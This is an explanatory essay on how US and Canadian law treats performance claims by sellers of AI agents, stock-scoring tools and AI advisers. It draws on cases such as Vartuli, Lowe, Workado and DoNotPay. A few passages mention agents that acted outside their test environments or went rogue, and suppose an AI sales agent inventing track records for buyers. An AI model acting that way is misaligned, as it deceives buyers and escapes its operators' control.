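# Regulating performance claims made by sellers of AI agents and AI advice

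## Performance claims and the origins of their regulation

A performance claim is a statement to buyers about the results that a product or adviser has achieved or will achieve. Sellers of investment advice have long worked under special rules about such claims. In the United States, federal law has covered tip sheets (newsletters and similar services that sell recommendations to buy or sell investments) since 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, has had a rule on advisers' advertisements since 1961. Much of that rule concerned track records, which are the results of past recommendations, offered as evidence of skill.

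Software companies now make very similar claims for AI products that answer customers, pick stocks or plan a household's finances. The question is which of the older regulation's requirements on evidence, calculation, warnings and checking fit these claims, and whether those requirements worked well enough in finance to be worth copying.

### Three products and four kinds of claim

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as making calls, purchases or trades, with little supervision. Fin, for example, handles customer-service queries for businesses. Its seller claims on its website that Fin has an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 12,000 customers.

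AltIndex sells a forecasting tool that gives about 2,000 stocks a daily "AI score". In September 2025, it announced that the 18 stocks it had scored at 70 or more six months earlier had since gained 47.5% on average. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained 19% over the same period.

The third product is automated financial advice, meaning software-generated guidance on a person's own money. Origin's *ChatGPT Scored 82.5 on Its Own Personal Finance Benchmark* claims in its headline that the company's AI adviser scored 98.3% on the "actual" exam for Certified Financial Planners, a professional credential, but discloses further down that the test consisted of 6,000 sample questions. Origin's help article *How accurate is AI Advisor* reports a different score, 96.4%, and credits it to "independent testing" without naming the tester.

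Claims for all three products fall into four kinds, and each needs different evidence. One kind is the claim about predicted results. For example, *Stock & ETF Rankings Powered by AI* (2026), a marketing email from AltIndex's rival Danelfin, describes the company's score as a rating of each stock's probability of beating the market over the next three months.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could prove it wrong |
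|---|---|---|
| Past results | AltIndex: 47.5% in six months | The full record of past picks or tasks |
| Predicted results | Danelfin: chance of beating the market in three months | Later events, after the buyer has paid |
| Accuracy or capability | Origin: 98.3% on exam questions | Tests on tasks like the buyer's own |
| Method | Fin: runs on the seller's own AI models | Inspection of the system itself |

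Sellers usually mix these kinds of claims. On the web page that reports Fin's 76% average, the seller also promises that Fin can resolve "every customer issue, no matter how complex". This cannot be literally true, since Fin leaves about a quarter of issues unresolved. AltIndex reports six months of past results and concludes in the same post that high scores point to stocks with "a strong likelihood of beating the market". Many purchases depend on this inference from past to future, because buyers value a past result mainly as evidence of a future one. A claim about past results can therefore be accurate and still lead the buyer to a bad conclusion.

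AI washing is the use of false or exaggerated claims about method and capability, specifically about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, models the concept on greenwashing, the practice of overstating a product's environmental merits, and observes that outsiders struggle to verify both kinds of claim. Elsayed's examples include a company that relabels a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered" and one that advertises a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work. The typology also includes ethics pledges with no controls behind them, which do not concern product performance. AI washing does not cover every misleading performance claim, since a seller whose AI is real can still mislead buyers by showing only its best months.

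### Why buyers cannot easily check

Economists call expert services "credence goods" when the better-informed seller can exploit the buyer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) applies the idea to simulated markets in which AI systems trade such services with one another. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that someone who deploys an agent knows little about its abilities beforehand, especially in a new setting, and may find it hard to tell afterwards whether it did the job well.

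With investment advice, much of the difficulty is noise. Investors commonly judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate of interest, divided by the standard deviation of the returns (a measure of how widely they swing). Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, work out how high the ratio must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Write S for the annual Sharpe ratio and T for the length of the record in years. If returns in one month do not depend on those in the last, a record passes their 90% test when

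S × √T ≥ 1.645.

Over two years, the seller therefore needs a ratio of about 1.16. The required ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of time, so a seller with half that ratio needs four times as long. A seller with a ratio of 0.5 needs almost eleven years, which is longer than most newsletter subscribers will wait to find out whether the newsletter is any good.

The test is also more lenient than it sounds. The 90% means that a seller with no skill would land that far from zero, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Half of those results would be positive, so about fifty out of a thousand unskilled sellers would have an impressive two-year record to advertise. Benhamou and colleagues call the 90% a "skill percentage", which is easy to misread as the probability that the seller has skill.

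Much of AltIndex's 47.5% gain may have come from two of its 18 stocks, Nebius and Astera Labs, which rose by 383% and 225%. If the 47.5% is a simple average, the other 16 stocks gained about 15% on average, less than the index. The score could still be useful, since a good stock-picker may earn most of the profit from a few large winners, but six months of data is not enough to distinguish skill from luck.

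Noise matters much less for a product such as Fin, whose seller counts two million resolutions a week, because chance barely affects the average at that volume. The doubts are about what counts as a resolution and whether a new customer's queries will resemble those of existing customers.

Results also arrive late. A buyer of retirement advice may learn only after decades how the plan turned out, and will never see how the alternative would have done. Until then the evidence comes mostly from the seller. In *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), which sets out its current advertising rule, the SEC says it regulates adviser advertising partly because an adviser's interest in attracting investors may conflict with the investors' interests, and the adviser controls the content, timing and placement of its advertisements.

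In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can decline when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good products find the price too low and leave. Average quality then falls, and the price falls with it. He called this a market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the argument to public directories in which AI agents find other agents to hire. An agent advertises its skills there, but the agent hiring it cannot see how reliable it is.

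In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested human buyers in a market of this kind. Their 330 participants each made 30 judgements, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether a lender should approve a loan. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. A third of the lemons had a high accuracy score, as a real product might if it did well on tests but badly in use.

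The scores gave only partial information, but participants who saw them avoided many of the lemons and did better, by enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. High scores were less reliable when there were more lemons. With three lemons among the ten systems, seven of the eight systems with high scores were good, but with nine lemons, only one of the four was. No seller in the experiment lied about a score. Participants who saw no scores learned only a little over the 30 rounds, although they found out after every decision whether it had been right. Buyers of investment advice rarely get such fast or clear feedback.

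### From the 1940 Act to the Marketing Rule

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 was the last of a series of federal laws that followed the stock market crash of 1929. Justice Arthur Goldberg told its history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). In 1935 Congress had ordered the SEC to study investment trusts, and the agency extended the study to investment advisers, mainly those who counselled clients personally. Congress nevertheless wrote the Act to cover anyone who advised others for pay, "either directly or through publication or writings", which included publishers of tip sheets. An early draft of the bill listed the profession's abuses. The list was later dropped, apparently because leading advisers, who blamed the abuses on a fringe, feared for the reputation of their young profession.

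The Act banned fraud on clients in general terms. In 1960 Congress gave the SEC power to define particular fraudulent practices by rule, and in November 1961 the agency used that power to regulate advertising. The rule banned testimonials outright. It also barred advisers from citing profitable past picks unless they supplied or offered a list of all their picks from at least the past year. The SEC's *Advertisements by investment advisers* (2007) reproduces the rule almost as the agency first wrote it.

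Another clause barred advisers from claiming that any "graph, chart, formula or other device" was enough by itself to determine what to buy or sell, or when. An adviser who claimed only that the device would help had to disclose its limitations prominently. The SEC wrote this clause for paper charts and mechanical trading formulas, but a stock-scoring model is also a formula.

The case Goldberg was deciding concerned a monthly tip sheet that Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the publisher bought shares in a company, recommended them to readers as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit when the price rose within days. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. The SEC asked for an injunction requiring the publisher to disclose them. Two lower courts refused, the second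 by five votes to four, because the SEC had not shown that the publisher intended to harm clients or that clients had lost money.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 1963. Goldberg reasoned that courts had developed the law of fraud around sales of land and other tangible things, and that it was "ill-suited to the sale of such intangibles as advice and securities". An adviser was also a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first, and so owed clients full disclosure of the material facts. This duty applied even if the publisher honestly believed in its recommendations.

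The case concerned secret trading, and the SEC did not base it on false figures in the reports. It bears on performance claims because the SEC no longer had to prove bad intent or a client's loss to obtain an order for disclosure, and an adviser could break the law by silence even if every sentence it printed was true. Goldberg limited this reasoning by stressing that the SEC wanted only a mild, preventive remedy and distinguishing it from criminal prosecutions and suits for damages. He also relied heavily on the adviser's duty of loyalty, which a company that sells software may not owe to its customers.

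The advertising rule then stood for almost sixty years with one minor amendment. In 1979 the SEC added a separate rule on cash payments to people who refer clients to an adviser. On 22 December 2020 it adopted the Marketing Rule, which replaced both. By then, the agency noted, some investors were getting all their advice from "robo-advisers", programs that generate advice by algorithm. The SEC's announcement (2020) describes a shift from flat bans towards general principles, with extra conditions for certain kinds of advertisement. For instance, advisers may now use testimonials if they make certain disclosures, and they must meet separate requirements when they advertise performance figures.

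The Marketing Rule took effect on 4 May 2021, and advisers had until 4 November 2022 to comply. In InvestmentNews' *SEC Marketing Rule* (2026), a trade-press guide, the lawyer Isaac Mamaysky urges advisers to treat the rule as a core daily obligation. The rule binds only advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be. It does not cover advisers that register with a state instead, many of them small firms, or "exempt reporting advisers", which file some reports with the SEC but need not register.

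### The other regulators

Much of what follows also concerns three other agencies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and related contracts, roughly as the SEC regulates securities, and it also regulates people who sell advice on trading them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in general. It can act against claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to the purchase, including claims about AI agents. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates India's securities markets, including the investment advisers and research analysts who sell recommendations.

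In the United States, the FTC is therefore mainly responsible for regulating claims about a customer-service agent such as Fin. For stock scores and financial planning software, the regulator depends on how the law classifies the seller, and sellers present themselves very differently. The full title of Origin's *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor* ends with "Regulated by the SEC". Under AltIndex's terms, users acknowledge that it offers no financial advice.

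## Which sellers the rules cover when software gives the advice

The Investment Advisers Act regulates investment advisers, a category that excludes most publishers. A company that sells stock scores may fall outside the SEC's rules on performance claims if its product resembles a newsletter more than a personal service. The same company would face stricter treatment if it sold signals for trading futures, because Congress distinguished advisers from publishers differently in futures law. The main court decisions date from 1985 to 2000 and concern newsletters and early trading software.

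### The publisher exclusion

The 1940 Act excludes publishers of newspapers, news magazines and financial publications from its definition of an adviser if the publication is "bona fide" and "of general and regular circulation". For more than forty years the SEC read this exclusion narrowly and applied the Act to newsletters whose main purpose was to give investment advice. Of the roughly 750 advisers that registered in the first year, 165 sold only publications that were the same for every reader.

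The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the SEC's reading in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Lowe's advisory company because of his criminal record, and when he kept publishing newsletters, it asked the courts to stop him. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress had meant to regulate people who give personalised advice "attuned to a client's concerns".

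Under the Court's test, the publisher's communications with subscribers must remain "entirely impersonal". The publication must also be "bona fide", or genuine, meaning that it offers disinterested commentary and does not promote shares in which the publisher has a stake. Lowe's record did not matter, because "bona fide" describes the publication and not the publisher. Finally, the publication must go to the general public regularly. Lowe's newsletters had appeared irregularly, but for Stevens it was enough that Lowe had not timed them to market events.

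An excluded publisher avoids registration, the Act's ban on fraud and the SEC's advertising rule, all of which apply only to advisers. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, objected that the majority had effectively overruled the *Capital Gains* decision of 1963, which applied the Act to a tip sheet. The majority replied that other laws against fraud remained available. White also thought the test unworkable because the SEC would need to know what shares a publisher owned to tell whether its advice was disinterested, and it could not demand this information from anyone it did not already know to be an adviser.

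Stevens noted in the newsletters' favour that nobody had accused them of containing false information, but he did not decide whether a publisher that lies about its past results is still "bona fide". He also left open how the Act treats an adviser who regularly sends the same advice to several clients.

The majority also did not decide whether the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, allows the government to make publishers of financial advice register. White did address that question, and concluded that the government may license a professional who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement in light of that client's circumstances. Without this "personal nexus", he reasoned, a licensing requirement restricts speech. He therefore agreed that Lowe could go on publishing, although he considered Lowe an adviser.

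### The Recurrence case

Futures fall under a separate law, the Commodity Exchange Act, which regulates "commodity trading advisors". The Act exempts publishers only if their trading advice is "solely incidental" to their business, so a company that sells nothing but trading advice does not qualify. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied this law to software.

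In 1989, Vartuli's company, AVCO, began selling Recurrence, a method for trading Swiss franc futures. The first version was a $1,500 book. Later versions were computer programs, and the fourth version cost $4,500. The user fed in live market prices, and the program displayed an instruction to buy or sell, with one price for taking profits and another for cutting losses. The user then phoned a broker and could read the order off the screen.

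AVCO's advertisements told buyers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and warned that they would need a "lack of ego". One advertisement claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704 between January 1989 and May 1995, "a return of 833% per year". AVCO seems to have calculated that figure by dividing the total gain by the number of years. The compound growth rate is about 88% a year. The results were simulated, so no account had earned either return. The advertisements did not mention this, and when potential buyers called to ask, Vartuli told them that the results came from actual trading.

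In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. AVCO Financial Corp* (1998), Judge John Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York compared AVCO's advertisements with records from three brokerage firms. AVCO had claimed profits on more than 75% of trades, and in some advertisements more than 80%. At one firm, 38% of the trades made on Recurrence's signals between September 1995 and June 1996 were profitable, and at another the figure was 43% over less than three months. Across the three firms, customers lost about $504,000 on the trades and paid another $282,000 in commissions. AVCO took in more than $4.1 million from 1,030 orders.

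Keenan found that AVCO and Vartuli had committed fraud, both in connection with futures trading and as a trading advisor, and had failed to register as an advisor. On appeal, Vartuli argued that any false statements concerned the sale of software, not futures. The Second Circuit disagreed, as the Fifth Circuit had in *R&W Technical Services v. CFTC*. The program's purpose was to tell users which trades to make, so false claims about the program were also false claims about the trades.

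Vartuli cited *Lowe* to argue that AVCO was a publisher. The appeals judges answered that *Lowe* had interpreted a different statute. They also found that AVCO did not qualify for the futures law's own publisher exclusion, because selling Recurrence's signals was its main business and it did not distribute them regularly. The signals appeared only when the market met the program's conditions. AVCO was therefore a trading advisor even if its advice was impersonal. Keenan had considered the advice personal, but the appeals judges doubted this because AVCO had not asked about customers' needs or resources.

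AVCO printed the CFTC's required warning about simulated results on its order form but not in its advertisements. It put the warning on a separate page and introduced it by saying that the figures were "Real Time Data" and that the CFTC required the disclaimer "on all market related literature". The court concluded that AVCO had designed this wording to make the warning look like a formality. It also held that the government may require such warnings because they are reasonably related to preventing deception.

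### When a program's output is speech

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, so the fraud findings raised few constitutional problems. The registration requirement was harder to justify because requiring people to register before they speak is a prior restraint, which US courts seldom allow. The judges accepted that words on a screen deserve the same protection as words on paper, and that trading advice from a computer can be fully protected speech.

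They nevertheless ruled that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not speech of that kind. AVCO had marketed it as an automatic system that left the user nothing to interpret. Its signals were supposed to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". For constitutional purposes, a person passing on the program's orders was no different from the program placing the trades electronically. The government could therefore punish AVCO for failing to register.

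The appeals court still rejected part of the injunction. Keenan had barred Vartuli and AVCO from acting as trading advisors unless they registered, and this order would have applied even if they had sold the same program as an academic commentary on the markets. The court told him to limit the ban to systems for automatic trading. It also warned against applying its reasoning to every instruction, since doctors, commanders and restaurant customers all give instructions. One of the three judges agreed with the result but thought the court should have avoided the constitutional questions.

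AVCO lost its free-speech defence largely because of its own advertising. A seller that called the same program a source of market information would have a better defence against registration, even if most users followed the signals just as obediently. The ruling therefore gives sellers a reason to make modest claims about how to use a product, but it does not protect false claims about results.

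### Publishers that won

A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a group of publishers had defeated the same registration requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. One of them, Robert Miner, sold a newsletter, a book, a trading course and software to about 500 subscribers. Some of his products gave specific buy and sell recommendations. He and Frank Taucher, another publisher, feared that registration would require them to hand over subscriber lists, and Taucher objected to audits of his home-based business.

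The judge found that everyone who entered the same prices and settings into Miner's software received the same output and had to interpret it themselves. Users entered no personal information, and the software could not place trades. None of the publishers advised customers individually. The judge described their business as selling ideas and held that making them register was an unconstitutional prior restraint. He distinguished the AVCO case because AVCO's customers could telephone for further advice and use brokers the company had authorised to trade on its signals.

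In September 1999 a federal court in Illinois reached the same conclusion about Commodity Trend Service (CTS), which published market analysis and recommendations. According to the Department of Justice, the court relied largely on White's opinion in *Lowe*. The CFTC (1999) pointed out in its notice of the ruling that the court still allowed it to apply the law's antifraud provisions.

CTS appealed against that part and lost in the Seventh Circuit's *Commodity Trend Service, Inc. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000). The company argued that the provisions protected only "clients", and that buyers of impersonal publications were not clients. The court found in several dictionaries that "client" can also mean a customer, and accepted the CFTC's broader reading. Two months earlier, the Second Circuit had remarked in the Recurrence case that people would not ordinarily call a software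 buyer a client, but it did not decide the question.

The Seventh Circuit also held that impersonal advisors have no fiduciary duty. CTS had pointed out that it might otherwise owe loyalty to two subscribers on opposite sides of the same trade. A seller of futures advice to the general public must not defraud its customers, but need not put their interests first. The rule against fraud addresses false performance claims without requiring sellers to get permission to publish, although an investigation may still harm the seller. CTS's sales fell by more than a quarter between 1996 and 1998, which the company blamed on the CFTC's inquiries, and two of its columnists stopped writing for fear of reprisals.

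The CFTC dropped most of its demands for registration in March 2000. The Institute for Justice represented the *Taucher* publishers, and its press release *First Amendment Lawsuit Ends CFTC's Campaign Against On-Line Publishers and Software Developers* (2000) reports that the agency exempted newsletter publishers, software developers and website operators from registration. The *Recurrence* ruling came six months later but concerned sales made before the exemption.

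### Four AI products

These decisions are hardest to apply to a general chatbot that a user asks about shares. It answers on demand, not on a schedule, and a user who types in their age, savings and debts can get advice tailored to them. Lowe did not contest a lower court's order barring him from running a telephone "hot line" for subscribers who wanted personal advice, and a chatbot is closer to that hot line than to his newsletters. But the Advisers Act covers only those in the business of advising on securities. A company whose chatbot answers questions on every subject can argue that it is in a different business, though that argument is much weaker if it advertises the chatbot's stock picks.

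A personalised AI adviser such as Origin's is the easiest to classify because it deals with one person's own finances, and both Stevens and White thought the government could regulate that kind of service. White wrote of a speaker "directly acquainted" with the client's circumstances, which an AI company's employees may never look at. But it would be odd if a firm could avoid regulation by automating the part of the job that Congress set out to regulate.

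Whether the rules cover a signal service depends on the market and on when the service sends its signals. AltIndex gives every subscriber the same daily scores, which probably makes it a publisher under *Lowe* as long as its commentary is disinterested. If so, the SEC's advertising rule does not cover its claim of a 47.5% gain. An alert sent whenever a share crosses some threshold is timed to market activity, so a company might be a publisher when it sends daily scores and an adviser when it sends alerts. AltIndex's disclaimer of financial advice would probably not settle the matter, since the judges in the Recurrence case looked at how AVCO had told buyers to use its signals.

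If the signals concern futures, the antifraud provisions apply even when the advice is impersonal. The CFTC continues to bring cases against sellers of trading recommendations. The Illinois State Bar Association's case summary *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Donelson* (2024) describes a fraud action against a company that sold such recommendations on commission. The Seventh Circuit upheld part of the judgment against the company's chief executive and reversed part.

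An agent that places trades is the hardest kind to present as a publication. Stevens thought it significant that Lowe could not control subscribers' money or make decisions for their accounts. A trading agent may be able to do both, and under the Recurrence ruling a program that trades automatically is not protected speech. It is less clear which company is responsible. A company that sells a ready-made trading agent and advertises its returns has done much the same as AVCO, but the developer of a general-purpose agent has not sold a trading system in that way if a user connects the agent to a brokerage account and tells it to trade.

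### Claims that an AI agent makes in conversation

Vartuli made some of his false claims by telephone, and Keenan counted them among the statements that induced people to buy. An AI sales agent can now handle such calls, and it may quote a track record that no employee wrote or approved.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, spoke about responsibility for AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), his position is that a business remains responsible when it gives software the power to act. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that Ferguson criticised describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to protect companies from liability.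 He also wanted to use existing law before considering new powers.

Ferguson's remarks are not a binding rule, and he made them after a series of security incidents in which agents had acted outside their test environments. They still extend naturally to sales claims, because the FTC judges a claim by its likely effect on consumers, and an invented track record can mislead a buyer even if no one at the company knew about it.

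Laws that require intent are harder to apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit agents poorly, because the main federal statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts also doubt more broadly that US law covers agents that go rogue. Futures fraud could raise a similar problem. Keenan found that AVCO made its claims with "scienter", roughly a guilty state of mind, which would be hard to prove if software had made up a figure without anyone's knowledge.

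A company could not rely on that excuse for long. Vartuli kept advertising extraordinary profits after customers had told him about their losses, and a company that keeps an agent running after learning that it invents results would be in a similar position. Records of the agent's conversations would show what the company could have known. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. The most useful log for a sales agent would be a copy of what it told each buyer.

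The business that uses an agent and the company that built it may also bear different responsibilities. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish the developer of a general tool just because other people could use it to deceive. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025, after he became chairman. On this view, a shop would answer for what its AI agent tells shoppers, and the agent's developer would answer for its own claims to the shop.

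Adding a conversational agent could also change how the law classifies a seller of investment advice. Some of AVCO's customers phoned to ask whether to follow a particular signal, and AVCO sometimes told them not to. The judge in *Taucher* cited that service as a reason to treat AVCO differently from an ordinary publisher. A newsletter that adds a chatbot to answer the same question offers a similar service, and its advice becomes more personal if the chatbot first asks subscribers how much they have to invest.

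## The evidence a seller must hold before making a claim

A company that avoids the Advisers Act by qualifying as a publisher must still comply with the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 of that law bans deceptive practices in most industries. A seller breaks it by making a false performance claim, or by making a claim without having good evidence for it at the time, even if the claim is true. This evidence is called substantiation. The FTC's cases against two AI companies, Workado and DoNotPay, show how much substantiation the agency expects.

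### How the FTC reads an advertisement

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. The agency first works out what the advertisement claims. The words of an express claim settle its meaning. An implied claim is one that consumers take from an advertisement although the seller never states it. The agency identifies implied claims by examining the whole advertisement, including which phrases the seller has placed side by side. If the meaning is still unclear, the agency needs outside evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement.

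The claim must then be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to show that the claim actually misled anyone. Sellers are not responsible for outlandish misreadings, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond, so it would judge claims about a trading program for professionals differently from claims about one for retired people.

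The FTC also warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. This is a problem for Origin's headline about the "actual" planners' exam, which the company qualified only further down the page.

Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect which products consumers buy or how they use them. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of information about a product's central characteristics. A seller that advertises an accuracy figure will therefore struggle to argue that the figure was immaterial.

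The agency is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. That reason for caution is weakest for investment and legal advice, which people buy less often and find hard to judge.

### A reasonable basis

In 1972, in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC announced that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for their claims before publishing them. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, records the agency's warning that a claim made without that basis is illegal even if it is true.

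The FTC's policy statement on substantiation (1984) explains that an objective claim about a product implies that the seller has good reason to believe it. Consumers would rely on the advertisement less if they knew that the seller was guessing. A seller who guesses therefore deceives consumers about the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true.

How much evidence the seller needs depends first on what the advertisement promises. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove it. Origin credits one of its scores to "independent testing", so by this standard it needs a test that someone independent really carried out. If the advertisement does not mention or imply any particular support, the FTC weighs six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

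- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For many AI products, these factors favour a demanding standard. A seller can often test a classifier or a customer-service agent in days, using examples whose right answers it already knows. The cost factor is harder to apply to a stock score, which may need a decade of results to rule out luck. The FTC does not say whether such a high cost lowers the standard or means that nobody can make the claim yet. The last factor suggests that nobody can, because few statisticians would accept a short record as evidence of skill. AltIndex could still report its six-month gain as history, provided buyers did not take it as a forecast.

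A seller must have its evidence before it advertises a claim, and a study commissioned after the FTC starts asking questions does not meet that requirement. The FTC may consider later evidence only when deciding whether to bring a case, judging whether the seller's earlier evidence was adequate, or deciding how broad an order to impose. It often declines to sue over a claim that later evidence proves true.

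### The rules for advisers and for Canadian sellers

The SEC's Marketing Rule similarly bars advisers from advertising a material fact unless they have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate it if the SEC asks. Canada's Competition Act is more specific. It requires sellers to base any public claim about the performance of a good or service on an "adequate and proper test".

| | FTC | SEC Marketing Rule | Canada's Competition Act |
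|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Objective claims, express or implied | Material statements of fact | Claims about performance, efficacy or length of life |
| What the seller needs | A reasonable basis | A reasonable belief that it can supply evidence on demand | An adequate and proper test |
| When | Before the claim | The belief when advertising, the evidence when the SEC asks | Before the claim |
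| Who has the burden of proof | The seller shows what it relied on; the FTC must prove this inadequate | The SEC, but it presumes a breach if the adviser produces nothing | The seller |

The Marketing Rule is slightly more lenient about timing, since an adviser may assemble its evidence after publishing if it had good reason to think the evidence was available. This works for facts a firm can look up, such as how many clients it has, but less well for a prediction model's performance, because nobody knows what a test will show before running it.

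Under Canada's rule, a seller can be penalized for an untested claim even if no one has shown it to be false. Rogers, a phone company, advertised that customers of its Chatr service would have fewer dropped calls than customers of new rival networks. In 2013 an Ontario court rejected the argument that this was false or misleading, but found that Rogers had not tested the claim in certain cities before advertising it there. The court later ordered the company to pay C$500,000.

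A seller that has done no testing will probably lose under any of these rules. The burden of proof matters more when the seller has run a test that the regulator considers inadequate. The seller of an AI agent has the system, the logs and the engineers who designed the test, while the regulator must investigate to get access to them. Canada's approach of making the seller prove that its test was adequate therefore seems better suited to AI products.

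### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado sold an AI Content Detector, which estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. From September 2023 to August 2024, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The number at issue in the FTC's *Complaint* came from a real test, so the case is not simply about a wrong number.

Workado advertised that its AI-text detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether text was human or AI-generated, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The FTC alleged that Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model. Two students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT.

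*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje, reports that their academic detector was 98.2% accurate on research abstracts and caught 99.7% of those ChatGPT wrote. Workado's users mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best result was 74.5% accuracy, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The students had published these results too, but Workado advertised the academic result and ran no tests of its own.

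The two lower figures measure different things. Suppose they come from the same test and half of the texts were AI-written. In a batch of 1,000, the detector would miss 234 of the 500 AI-written texts and wrongly flag about 21 of the 500 human ones, making 255 errors. At 98.3% accuracy it would make 17. The FTC blurred the distinction in its April 2025 press release by giving 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. Many of Workado's customers, though, wanted to know whether a detector would catch their own AI-written copy. For them 53% was the more relevant figure, and it is barely better than chance.

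Workado could truthfully have advertised 98% accuracy on research abstracts written by people or ChatGPT. Its general claim needed evidence from the kinds of text customers would submit and from the other AI systems it named. The same problem can arise outside marketing, as a different detector by the same students shows. They trained it on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts, and scored it with F1, a measure that combines how many AI texts a detector catches with how often its flags are right. It scored 99.7% on the Wikipedia texts and 82.9% on the abstracts, so either figure alone would give a buyer a poor idea of how it performs on the other kind of text.

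Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 bars the company from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", which means objective work by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. Workado needs this evidence each time it repeats a claim, and the evidence must be timely. A company that replaces the model inside its product could hardly meet this standard with a test of the old model.

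The most useful part of the order for other sellers is its list of records. Workado must keep its test data and its reasons for choosing its methods and metrics. It must also document any steps it took to keep training examples out of the test, and explain why the test data suit the product's expected uses, which would have exposed the original mistake. The company must also keep any evidence against a claim, including customers' complaints, for five years after the claim last appears.

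Buyers may not see this evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says Workado must post a summary of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although one clause still refers to it by name. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The agency can therefore punish Workado if its next test is poor, but it will have to request the records to find out.

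### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay's claims included no figures to check. The company charged $36 every two months for a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised demand letters, divorce settlements and small-claims lawsuits, and its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* describing the service as "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a high-school student wrote those words for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

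The FTC took DoNotPay's advertising as a whole to claim that the service operated like a human lawyer, applying the law to each subscriber's situation. Evidence for that claim would have to compare the service's work with a lawyer's. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never made such a comparison, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and that it had not hired lawyers to do so. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault supplied a "short phrase" about the incident, and the service produced a half-page letter that repeated the phrase, demanded money and warned of a costly judgment.

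For this claim, the FTC charged that DoNotPay's statements were false *or* unsubstantiated. The absence of testing was enough to support the charge, so the FTC did not need to measure how much worse the service was than a lawyer. The FTC charged two other claims only as false. DoNotPay had advertised a tool that could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the tool could not do, and had listed features that were not available to subscribers.

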